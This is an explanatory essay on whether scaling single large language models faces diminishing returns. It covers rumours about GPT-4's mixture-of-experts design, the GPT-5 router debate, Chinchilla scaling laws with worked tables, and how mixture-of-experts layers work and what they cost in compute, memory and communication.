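# Is training one large AI model becoming too expensive, and do modular designs show diminishing returns?

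## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. The best-known examples are OpenAI's GPT models, which run the chatbot ChatGPT. For several years the leading laboratories improved such models mainly by making each new one larger and training it on more text. Since 2023 some observers have argued that this method is no longer worthwhile. They point to newer systems, which seem to combine several models or sub-networks where older ones relied on a single network. Others suspect that laboratories adopted these designs because good text is scarce, or just to save money.

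Training starts with pretraining. Engineers feed the model a very large body of text and code, cut into tokens, which are pieces of text somewhat shorter on average than an English word. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it would have given that token a slightly higher probability. A model's size is its number of parameters. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large corpus. He thinks most of the other techniques in modern AI harness what pretraining produces. Some of them belong to post-training, the later phase in which engineers shape the pretrained model's behaviour.

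Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes. It grows with the number of parameters and the number of tokens, so a model twice as large takes roughly twice as much compute to train on the same text. A larger model also takes more arithmetic to answer each question.

Engineers track pretraining by its loss, also called log-perplexity. If a text reads "the capital of France is Paris", a model gets a small penalty if it gave "Paris" a probability of 90 per cent and a large one if it gave it 5 per cent. The loss is the average penalty on text the model did not see in training, so lower is better. OpenAI, for instance, measures its models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Researchers have fitted curves, called scaling laws, that predict how far the loss will fall as parameters, tokens and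 compute grow. Much of the argument is about whether those curves still hold and whether further scaling is worth the money.

### The rumour about GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 but did not disclose its size, data or internal structure. On 20 June, according to the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, George Hotz said on the podcast Latent Space that GPT-4 was an eight-way mixture of experts with 220 billion parameters in each part. Hotz, a programmer outside OpenAI, was known for unlocking the iPhone and had founded the self-driving company Comma.ai. A mixture of experts is a model that contains several sub-networks and uses only a few of them for any given token. Hotz was critical of the approach, saying that mixtures are what you do "when you're out of ideas".

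Hotz then acted out how he thought OpenAI had got there. In his account, the company wanted a better model but could not really make one bigger than 220 billion parameters. It had tried training for longer, but had already "maxed that out" and was getting diminishing returns, so it trained eight models. Hotz added that anyone willing to spend eight times the money could do the same, and he took OpenAI's secrecy as a sign that it was hiding something unexciting.

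People have since remembered this as a claim that bigger models and longer training had both stopped improving results. Hotz's words support that reading for longer training, but about size he said that OpenAI *could not* go bigger, and he gave no reason. Some six minutes earlier, he had told his hosts that making a model bigger can always improve it, but also makes it harder to run, because ten times the parameters means ten times the arithmetic for every answer. He had also explained the size of Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model by what fits comfortably on the hardware. So the interview that launched the argument also contains two ordinary reasons to stop enlarging a model that have nothing to do with diminishing returns.

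The factual claim was a rumour, and OpenAI has never confirmed it. Hotz himself said he knew only some rough numbers about how OpenAI had trained GPT-4, and the podcast's show notes ask readers not to obsess over a discussion that was "mostly rumor". The Algorithmic Bridge reports that Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the programming framework PyTorch who worked at Meta, repeated the claim later that day, and that Mikhail Parakhin, who led Microsoft's work on AI for Bing, had hinted at it the day before. None of the three worked at OpenAI. Even if the numbers are right, they describe only what OpenAI built, and the explanation of why it did so is Hotz's own.

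### Two readings of one rumour

Within days the rumour reached LessWrong, an internet forum whose members have discussed AI for many years. One commenter thought it deserved a good deal of scepticism, but said it would fit well with OpenAI's failure, as the commenter remembered it, to improve substantially on GPT-3 for a full year. The commenter suggested that the scaling laws might have failed, or that OpenAI might have run out of usable data and adopted the mixture as a workaround. In either case, the commenter suspected that AI progress was slowing because the laboratories had already made the easy gains.

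The same commenter relied on a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Meyer (2023) reports that Altman told an audience at MIT in April 2023 that "we're at the end of the era" of giant models, and that OpenAI would make its models better in other ways. His reason was that capability is a better target than parameter count. He also mentioned physical limits on how many data centres the company could build and how fast. Both points are compatible with larger models still being better.

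*OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* (Habib, 2023) summarizes a meeting Altman soon held with a group of software developers. According to these notes, Altman said that articles announcing the end of giant models had misrepresented him. OpenAI's internal data, he said, suggested that the scaling laws still held and that larger models would keep performing better. But the models could not keep growing at the same pace. The company had made them millions of times bigger in a few years, and from then on would more likely double or triple their size each year. The notes are second-hand, and Altman had a commercial interest in saying that his method still worked. Copies of the notes survive, but the original page now carries only a notice that its publisher removed the content at OpenAI's request.

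Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong commenter, drew the opposite conclusion from Hotz's numbers. Asked whether they meant that scaling had hit a limit, he answered that they left more room for straightforward scaling than he had expected. He reasoned that larger models are best trained on more text, so if GPT-4 had been a single dense model (one that uses every parameter on every token) with, say, 600 billion parameters, it would already have nearly used up the good text in existence. OpenAI could then barely have reached a GPT-5 by scaling the same design. With a mixture of smaller experts, there was probably quite a lot of text left, and the company would not run out soon even if it never learned to generate useful training text. Nesov also expected funding to last for some time, provided that the models automated enough work to pay for their successors.

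The two commenters disagreed because they compared the rumoured GPT-4 with different things. The sceptic compared it with the giant single model that OpenAI would have built if everything had gone well, so the mixture looked like a retreat. Nesov compared it with a single model that would have exhausted the supply of text. We can't tell which comparison is right from the number or size of the experts.

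### The revival in 2025

By late 2024 the argument had spread to the business press and no longer depended on Hotz. Fast Company's *Why the ‘one AI model to rule them all’ myth* said that scaling up single models was bringing diminishing returns, and predicted that systems of several models would replace them. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* relayed reports from OpenAI employees that the company's next model, Orion, had improved on its predecessor by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

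In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5. In ChatGPT it was a set of models with a router that sent each question to one of them, and this time the company described the arrangement openly. The release disappointed many users. Newport recalls in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* that people had hoped for a leap like the earlier ones and got a product that "seemed to be just fine".

In *GPT-5* (2025), Michael Rovatsos, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, connected the disappointment with the router. He wrote that the emphasis on routing "may well be an admission" that language models cannot get much better. In the university's reprint, he also remarks in passing that OpenAI did not claim to have used new training data, because it was already using more or less everything available. He offers no evidence for this.

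Others were less cautious. Penn (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Reveals a Shocking Truth*, concludes from GPT-5's use of a router that the industry has hit a wall of diminishing returns on single dense models. Penn is a marketing consultant, and his piece is useful here mainly because it states the inference so plainly. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, collected more reactions. Aiden Chaoyang He, a co-founder of the company TensorOpera, wrote that OpenAI lacked the ability to train a super-large model and had resorted to a router. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said that the capacity of single models was "actually saturating". The first of these two complaints is that OpenAI cannot build a bigger model, while the second is that a bigger model would not be much better.

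Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Laboratories used to improve their best systems by training one larger model, on more text and for longer.
2. Their newer systems combine several models or several experts.
3. A laboratory would choose such a design only if a larger single model no longer brought a worthwhile gain.
4. So larger single models no longer bring a worthwhile gain.

The weak step is premise 3, which infers the reason for a design choice from the choice itself. A laboratory would have plenty of use for a router even if its bigger models were still improving on schedule. The Algorithmic Bridge put ChatGPT's audience at 700 million people a week, many of whom ask easy questions, and sending those questions to the most expensive model wastes money. The router also brought better models to people who had never picked one from the menu, and the share of free users who reached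 a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent. Premise 2 has problems too. It rests partly on the unconfirmed rumour, and it groups a mixture of experts, which is one model, with a router that picks between separate models. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, also pointed out to Goldman that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4 had a router as well.

The proponents partly concede this. Penn, soon after announcing his wall, says that nobody needs the heaviest model to summarise an email. Rovatsos compares routing with "meta-reasoning", a line of AI research from the 1990s about when further thinking is worthwhile, which is a good reason to build a router at any time. Another proponent, He, told Goldman that the scaling laws still hold in theory.

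A better argument for the same conclusion does not depend on the router. If a much larger model had been as big an advance as GPT-4 was over GPT-3, OpenAI would presumably have centred the launch on it, and it did not. But this too has another possible explanation. The Algorithmic Bridge suspects that GPT-5 was smaller than the models it replaced, since OpenAI allowed paying users more messages with it, and holds that the company was short of chips, not data. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5*, likewise complains that people judged the release as a scale-up in compute when it was not one. If GPT-5 was not a larger model, its release is not evidence that larger models fail.

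The conclusion could still have been true at the time. After OpenAI published loss figures for its models in November 2026, thezvi found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But Cotra and Denain note that since early 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times faster than before. So observers in 2025 may have been right that pretraining at OpenAI had slowed, although they could not have learned why from a router. They may have been wrong to treat the slowdown as a limit.

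Several reasons could lead a laboratory to combine models when it might have trained a larger one:

- Training cost: the larger model would be better, but the laboratory lacks the money, chips or time to train it.
- Falling returns: the laboratory could train the larger model, but the improvement would be too small to justify the effort.
- Data exhaustion: the larger model needs more good human-written text than the laboratory can get.
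- Polluted data: text is plentiful, but AI systems wrote so much of it that training on it makes models worse.
- Cheaper serving: the laboratory wants to spend less on each answer, whatever a larger model could do. Doug, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp*, take a commercial view of this kind, and see the release as aimed at earning money from ChatGPT's free users.

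These reasons overlap. A laboratory that runs short of good text will also see its returns fall, because a bigger model gains less from its size without new text to train on. Bad text would have a similar effect. Slower improvement in the loss is therefore as consistent with a data shortage as with a limit on the models themselves. But a laboratory could adopt a router solely to cut serving costs, even if pretraining were still improving as fast as ever.

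## What does "diminishing returns" mean for a single model?

In pretraining, each additional unit of compute has always improved a model less than the one before. Researchers had measured how fast these gains shrink well before GPT-4 appeared, although Penn and others wrote of diminishing returns as a new problem for large models. Any claim that scaling has stopped working has to be compared with those measurements.

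### How loss depends on size and text

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the loss of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters followed power laws. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. Doubling the parameters, given enough text, multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Using ten times the compute, allocated optimally, cut the loss by about 11 per cent. The paper reported no departure from these trends at the upper end, but noted that the loss would have to flatten out before reaching zero.

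Their formulas had no term for the level at which it would do so. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added one. This team, at Google's laboratory DeepMind, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The three terms on the right stand for three sources of error:

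- E is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Nobody can know for certain which word follows "my favourite colour is".
- A/N^α is the penalty for the model's limited size. A sets how large the penalty is, and α how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the penalty for limited training, since the model has seen only so much text and made only so many adjustments.

The original fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The two penalties make up the reducible loss, the part that more scale can remove. In information theory, the floor is the entropy of the text, a measure of how unpredictable it is. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states that any model's loss equals this entropy plus a term for the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones.

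Training compute C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction, for a total of about six operations per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues also counted the operations in detail, and 6ND was within about 10 per cent of their count for every model they checked.

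With a fixed budget, a larger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised a laboratory with ten times the compute to make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments and is gradually lowered over a run. Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for every model and treated losses partway through as the results of shorter runs. A run stopped in the middle of a long schedule does worse than one planned to end there, so training on less text looked less effective than it was.

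The DeepMind researchers tested their advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as their earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had fewer parameters (70 billion versus 280 billion) but was trained on more tokens (1.4 trillion versus 300 billion). It beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. So as early as 2022, the scaling law could lead a laboratory to build a smaller model.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later revised the constants. Without access to the original data, it recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure. The refit put the floor at 1.82 and raised β from 0.28 to 0.37. The original team confirmed that the values differed partly because its fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. Rounding made the published values even less accurate. For a model like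 Chinchilla, the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refitted ones imply about 20, in line with the original team's two other methods and the model it trained. The refit still supports the advice to increase model size and training text together, and *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed that advice by refitting the formula to 115 points read from a published figure.

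### Ten times the compute

For Chinchilla, the original constants before rounding (E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849) give a size penalty of 0.085 and a training penalty of 0.142. Adding these to the floor gives a loss of about 1.92. The loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a loss of 1.92 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15 per cent for the true next token, compared with about 18 per cent for a perfect predictor.

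Suppose a laboratory increases its compute tenfold several times, each time dividing it as the formula recommends. The figures are rounded.

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 6.3 billion | 0.26 trillion | 0.421 | 2.115 | |
| 10^23 | 18 billion | 0.92 trillion | 0.295 | 1.988 | 0.126 |
| 10^24 | 52 billion | 3.2 trillion | 0.207 | 1.900 | 0.088 |
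| 10^25 | 148 billion | 11 trillion | 0.145 | 1.838 | 0.062 |
| 10^26 | 424 billion | 39 trillion | 0.101 | 1.795 | 0.043 |

In each row, the reducible loss is 30 per cent lower than in the row above. The share stays constant because, at the best split, the reducible loss is proportional to C raised to the power −αβ/(α + β). With these exponents the power is −0.155, and 10^−0.155 is 0.70. Since each step removes the same share of a smaller remainder, the absolute gain shrinks from the first step. Halving the reducible loss takes about 88 times the compute. With the refitted constants, each tenfold increase in compute removes 34 per cent and halving takes about 49 times the compute, but the absolute gain still shrinks at each step.

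Improvement doesn't abruptly stop anywhere in this table, though the last column shows that the latest tenfold increase produced about a third as much improvement as the first.

### When the text runs short

Suppose instead that the laboratory reaches the row for 10^24 and can't find any more text. It keeps increasing its compute, but can use the extra compute only to add parameters.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss if text grows too | Loss if text stays at 3.2 trillion tokens |
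|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.900 | 1.900 |
| 10^25 | 1.838 | 1.849 |
| 10^26 | 1.795 | 1.825 |
| 10^27 | 1.764 | 1.815 |
| unlimited | 1.693 | 1.806 |

The training penalty of 0.112 never goes away, so it adds to the floor. An infinitely large model trained on this text would only match a well-balanced model with some 50 times the compute of the starting point. But the shortage is hard to see at first. The first tenfold increase still brings more than four fifths of the gain it would have brought with enough text, and the third only about a third. (The formula describes models that read their text about once, so a laboratory that repeats its text needs a different one.)

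Researchers don't all agree on how strict this limit is. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* derives a version in which the loss depends only on the larger of the two penalties, so growing one resource far beyond the other brings no benefit. In either version, a reader could mistake the right-hand column for a limit on large models.

Returns also diminish if the model stays the same size and the text grows. Hotz's story of OpenAI's longer training runs is an example. Kaplan and colleagues used the phrase "diminishing returns" in 2020 for this case, where one of the two resources stays fixed while the other grows. In the formula, the remedy is a larger model, so Hotz's story, even if true, gives no reason to think that a larger model would have disappointed.

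### Three claims in one phrase

"Diminishing returns" may mean that gains shrink at the rate the formula predicts. Researchers test this by training models of different sizes with the same methods and kind of text, then checking whether multiplying compute by a given factor always removes the same share of the reducible loss. If it does, returns are diminishing in this sense, as they already were when laboratories were most enthusiastic about scaling.

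A stronger claim is that large models have departed from the curve, so that their loss is higher than researchers expected from smaller models. Testing this requires a forecast made from small runs before the large one starts, and the large model's measured loss on the same held-out text. Losses from different laboratories can't be compared directly, because the curve's constants depend on how each laboratory splits text into tokens. The observer must also know the model's size and the amount of training text, because a higher loss can be a deliberate choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that laboratories deliberately train some small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models cost less to run. Such a model has a higher loss than the best possible one for its training compute. Even a proven departure wouldn't establish its cause, since poor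 training text or a badly tuned run can produce one as easily as a limit on the models themselves.

The third possible meaning is that a gain costs more than it is worth. Testing this requires knowing the price of training and running the larger model, the extra money or useful work it brings in, and what the same spending would have achieved elsewhere, for instance in post-training. Whether a model's loss lands on the curve or falls short of it doesn't determine whether the model is a good investment. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) separates the two questions by treating the compute in the formula as an abstract amount of work, whose practical burden also depends on other things. If the price of arithmetic falls tenfold, for example, the compute in the next row of the table costs no more than the compute in the previous row did.

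Commentators in 2025 rarely made clear which of these they meant. You's talk of saturation, for instance, seems to refer to a departure from the curve, but the disappointment with GPT-5 is at most evidence about whether the improvement was worthwhile.

### Small falls in loss, large changes in ability

A small drop in loss can reflect a large improvement in a model's answers, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most of them matter little to anyone. Suppose a model improves on only one token in a hundred, the one that carries the answer, and the probability it gives to the right answer rises from 10 to 90 per cent. The average loss falls by just 0.022, about half the drop from 1.838 to 1.795 that a laboratory gets by spending ten times as much in the last row of the first table.

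Small improvements matter even more on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 200 steps without an error in about 13 per cent of attempts. Raising its accuracy per step to 99.5 per cent raises that share to about 37 per cent.

For two real models, Gopher and Chinchilla, the original formula gives losses only 0.046 apart, or about 2 per cent, and the refitted formula gives an even smaller gap. Yet Chinchilla's average accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, was 67.5 per cent, which Hoffmann and colleagues describe as an improvement of more than 7 per cent over Gopher. The two models also differed in some details of training, so the difference in loss may not account for all of the improvement. Ability can also keep rising when the loss has almost stopped falling. In a comment on *A Quick Note on AI Scaling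 Asymptotes*, a forum post, a reader points to experiments in which models retrained for classification kept getting better at it as their original loss approached its floor.

A small fall in loss does not always bring a large gain in ability. The model may instead have improved on tokens that matter little to users. To find out, researchers have to test the abilities directly.

### The unknown floor

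All the percentages above depend on E, which no one has observed. Researchers estimate it by extending a fitted curve far beyond the models they have trained. The original analysis and the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues used the same experiments but produced estimates of 1.69 and 1.82 respectively. Suppose a model reaches a loss of 1.95 and a more expensive successor lowers it by 0.03. The successor has removed 12 per cent of the reducible loss if E is 1.69 and 23 per cent if E is 1.82, so whether the improvement is disappointing depends largely on an uncertain estimate.

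A more recent estimate is similarly uncertain. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) puts the floor at 0.593 bits per byte, a unit that doesn't depend on how a model splits up text. The lowest loss among the openly released models in that comparison, under the same conditions, was 0.638. The paper repeats its calculations with the floor at each value. If the floor is 0.593, about 7 per cent of the best model's loss can still be removed, but if it is 0.638, practically none can.

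The floor also makes loss curves appear to depart from the scaling law when they are following it. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, a review of the field, introduces the law in the usual way, as a straight line on a plot where each step along either axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor. The line is straight only if there is no floor. With a floor, the total loss bends towards the horizontal even when the law holds perfectly, so a bend in such a plot is not evidence of a departure. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that, in a fit to six models from the open Pythia series, leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. Subtracting the floor first would straighten the line, but that requires an extremely accurate value for it, especially for the largest models, which have little reducible loss left.

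A better fit doesn't necessarily reveal the true floor either. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), which compares two designs for models that handle both images and text, warns that if each design gets its own floor, the floors can absorb other differences between the designs. The paper checks its law for text against runs with five times the compute used to fit it, but forecasts for the largest models often have to extrapolate much further.

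Scaling laws are hard to fit in practice, as Weng discusses in her review, and the Chinchilla work shows some of the problems. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the curve of best losses was slightly bent, so extrapolating from small models gave different predictions than extrapolating from larger ones. The error bars were also too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the range published for one exponent would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) find that published studies disagree even on basics such as the best ratio of tokens to parameters, and that the choice of equation, training setup and fitting method can each affect the result.

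A correct fitting program doesn't remove the problem either. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training runs, fitted the Chinchilla formula to each in the standard way, and then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. It extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the set, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Part of this difference arose because the standard method didn't find the best fit. But in artificial data, the estimates from two curves that were both within 1 per cent of the best fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

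A laboratory that misses its forecast may therefore have fitted the wrong curve. To show that a large model has departed from the scaling law, the laboratory has to show that the model's loss lies above all the curves that fit the smaller models about equally well, not just above a single line drawn through a few points.

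## Does a mixture of experts replace end-to-end training?

A mixture of experts does not replace end-to-end training. Engineers train the gate and all the experts in one run towards one objective, as they do a dense model. The result is one model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, although Hotz spoke of OpenAI training eight models. Some laboratories do train parts of a model separately and join them afterwards, but the reasons they give do not include a failure of larger models.

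### How a mixture layer works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets every token draw on the tokens before it. A feed-forward network then processes each token on its own. A dense model has one such network in each layer and uses it for every token. In a mixture of experts, a layer has many of these networks, called experts, and a small component called the gate picks a few of them for each token.

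DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a well-documented example. Each of its mixture layers has 256 experts to choose from, of which the gate picks 8, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). A token reaches the layer as a long list of numbers, which represents what the model has computed about it so far. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out what happens next:

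1. The gate holds a list of the same length for each expert. It multiplies the token's list by the expert's list, number by number, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.
2. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token. The other 248 do nothing.
3. The gate divides each of the eight scores by their total, which gives eight weights that add up to 1.
4. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds the results together. It also adds the output of any shared experts, which process every token, and the token's original list.

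Suppose a layer has four experts that score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a token, and the two with the highest scores process it. Those two scores add up to 1.5, so the first expert's output gets a weight of 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 and the second's gets 0.6/1.5 = 0.4.

The gate and the experts can be trained together because the weights multiply the experts' outputs. This lets the training procedure calculate how a slightly higher or lower score would have changed the probability of the correct next token, and adjust the gate and the chosen experts accordingly. If an expert's output helped, the gate will score that expert higher on similar tokens. Nobody decides in advance which expert should handle which kind of text.

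A gate tends to send most tokens to a few experts if nothing corrects it, so those experts get most of the training and the rest learn little. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy of adding a penalty for uneven use to the loss. If the penalty is too heavy, the model learns to spread tokens evenly but predicts them less accurately. DeepSeek mainly uses a bias for each expert instead, lowering it slightly after any training step in which the expert received too many tokens and raising it slightly if the expert received too few. The bias affects which experts the gate picks but not how much their outputs count. Because this fixed rule sets the bias and the loss does not, the method is a small exception to end-to-end training.

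### Why the experts are not separate models

People often imagine the experts as small models that each handle one subject. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), for example, describes a selection of smaller specialised models, "one for maths, one for coding etc."

Despite its name, Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in 2023, is a single model, and none of its eight experts could write a sentence by itself. Eight separate models of 7 billion parameters would have 56 billion in total, but Mixtral has 46.7 billion because its experts share their attention layers, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. For each token, the gate chooses two of the eight experts at every layer, so the model uses about 13 billion parameters per token, and a token can pass through a different pair of experts at each layer.

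The picture fits newer models even less. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of 896 experts per token, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). Before the chosen experts process a token, the layer shortens the token's list of numbers from 7,168 to 3,584. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a study of how to run the model efficiently, gives dimensions that work out to about 33 million parameters per expert. The model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, 92 of which have experts. K3 therefore has about 82,000 experts, which together hold about 2.7 trillion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. Yet for each token, the 16 chosen experts in each layer supply slightly less than half of the 104 billion parameters in use. The rest belong to attention, the shared experts and other parts that every token passes through.

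### How much compute it saves

The rule that training takes roughly 6ND operations still works for a mixture of experts if N counts only the active parameters, the ones the model uses on each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed about 6 × 10^25 for the same text, or 18 times as many.

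The same calculation for four models gives the following figures. Those for K3's predecessor come from *Kimi K2* (2025).

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training operations per token | Same, for a dense model of equal total size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 13 billion | 0.08 trillion | 0.28 trillion | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 0.22 trillion | 4.0 trillion | 18 |
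| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 0.19 trillion | 6.0 trillion | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 0.62 trillion | 16.8 trillion | 27 |

These ratios overstate the benefit, because a dense model with 671 billion parameters would probably predict text better than DeepSeek-V3. It is fairer to compare how much compute each design needs to reach the same loss.

In an early comparison in 2021, Google researchers tested the Switch Transformer, which sent each token to a single expert. They reported that it pretrained up to seven times faster than a dense model with the same computing resources. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Ant Group, made a more systematic comparison in *Towards Greater Leverage*, using over 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters. They divided the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss by the compute a mixture needs to reach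 it. In one set of runs, they fixed the arithmetic per token and increased the number of experts from 2 to 256. The loss kept falling as the number of experts grew, and the sparsest models, which used 0.8 per cent of their experts at a time, had the lowest loss at every compute budget.

The team fitted a formula to such runs and used it to predict that a well-designed mixture could match a dense model with less than a seventh of the compute at a budget of 10^22 operations. They tested this by training a mixture with 0.85 billion active parameters (17.5 billion in total) and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture finished with a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on other tests. Both models were trained on far more text per parameter than Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, so the sevenfold saving applies to models trained this way. It might differ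 in a comparison with the dense model that reaches the same loss using the least compute.

Li and colleagues did more than 2,000 pretraining runs with smaller models of up to 300 million active parameters. They too found that adding experts kept improving the loss at equal compute per token, even when a layer held 128 times as many expert parameters as it used. Models that activated only one expert, as the Switch Transformer did, fell short of the general trend. Dense models did better at the two smallest sizes, 10 and 20 million active parameters. When the team trained these small models on 20 and 5 times as much text, respectively, the results came close to those at 50 million active parameters, where mixtures did better. So mixtures seem to need a minimum amount of training before they outperform dense models.

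In one experiment, the team split the feed-forward network of a dense model into two, four or eight pieces and kept all the pieces active, so the model had the same number of parameters as before. The model got worse as the number of pieces increased, so dividing a network into modules brought no benefit of its own. Mixtures of experts did better because they had more parameters in total, which makes it hard to see the design as a retreat from large models.

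It is less certain whether mixtures also slow the decline in returns. If adding experts changes only the constants of a scaling law, the reducible loss is lower at every budget, but each tenfold increase in compute still removes the same share of it. A change in the exponents would make that share larger. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) works out theoretically when adding experts mainly affects the constants. Ant Group's results suggest some change in the exponents as well, because the mixture's advantage grew with the budget. But most of those runs used no more than 3 × 10^20 operations, about a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

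Moonshot reports that K3 turns compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. The company also changed the attention design, the training recipe and the data, so the figure does not measure how much the changes to the experts contributed.

A shortage of text would be a poor reason to choose a mixture. Tian and colleagues found that, at a given compute budget, the best mixture does less arithmetic per token than the best dense model but trains on more tokens. At the largest budget used to fit their formulas, the best mixture trains on about 1.6 times as much text. Nesov expected a mixture to leave OpenAI with more unused text, but he compared it with a dense model of a fixed size. At equal compute, these results suggest that it would leave less. Repeating text also helps mixtures less. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), which compares dense models with mixtures of up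 to 256 experts, finds that mixtures overfit more to repeated data, meaning that they fit the training text at the expense of unseen text.

### What it costs in memory and communication

A mixture saves arithmetic, but the computer must still store every expert, because any token might need any of them. Ant Group's 17.5-billion-parameter model needed nearly three times as much memory as a dense 6.1-billion-parameter model that performed about as well. K3 stores its expert weights in a compact format of about four bits each, but the whole model still takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes. The parameters it uses on one token would fit into about 50 gigabytes.

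No single chip has that much memory, so engineers spread the experts over many. Dividing K3's experts among 32 devices puts 28 experts per layer on each. At every layer, tokens travel to the devices that hold their chosen experts, and the results travel back. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's announcement of the model, recommends serving it on 64 or more closely connected accelerators.

In training, this traffic can cancel much of the saving. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over eight machines with eight chips each and found that communication took about as long as computation. Its engineers scheduled the work so that one batch of tokens moves between machines while the chips process another, and they limited each token to at most four machines. They say these changes hid nearly all the communication time. Uneven demand causes further delays, because the other devices must wait for the one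 with the most popular experts. Some systems cap the number of tokens an expert can accept and let the excess skip the layer, but Li and colleagues got slightly better results when no tokens skipped it.

Tian and colleagues count only arithmetic, so a laboratory with slower connections or less skilled engineers would save less than sevenfold in time and money. A laboratory that solves these engineering problems has a reason to use the design at any scale, because it makes the model cheaper.

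### Why GPT-4 may have been a mixture

Hotz attributed GPT-4's rumoured design to diminishing returns. *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, published the same year by the semiconductor analysts at SemiAnalysis, gives a different explanation. It calls training costs "irrelevant" for large AI companies, which can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a run and have consistently got better results from scaling up. It says the real obstacle is inference, which means running the finished model for users.

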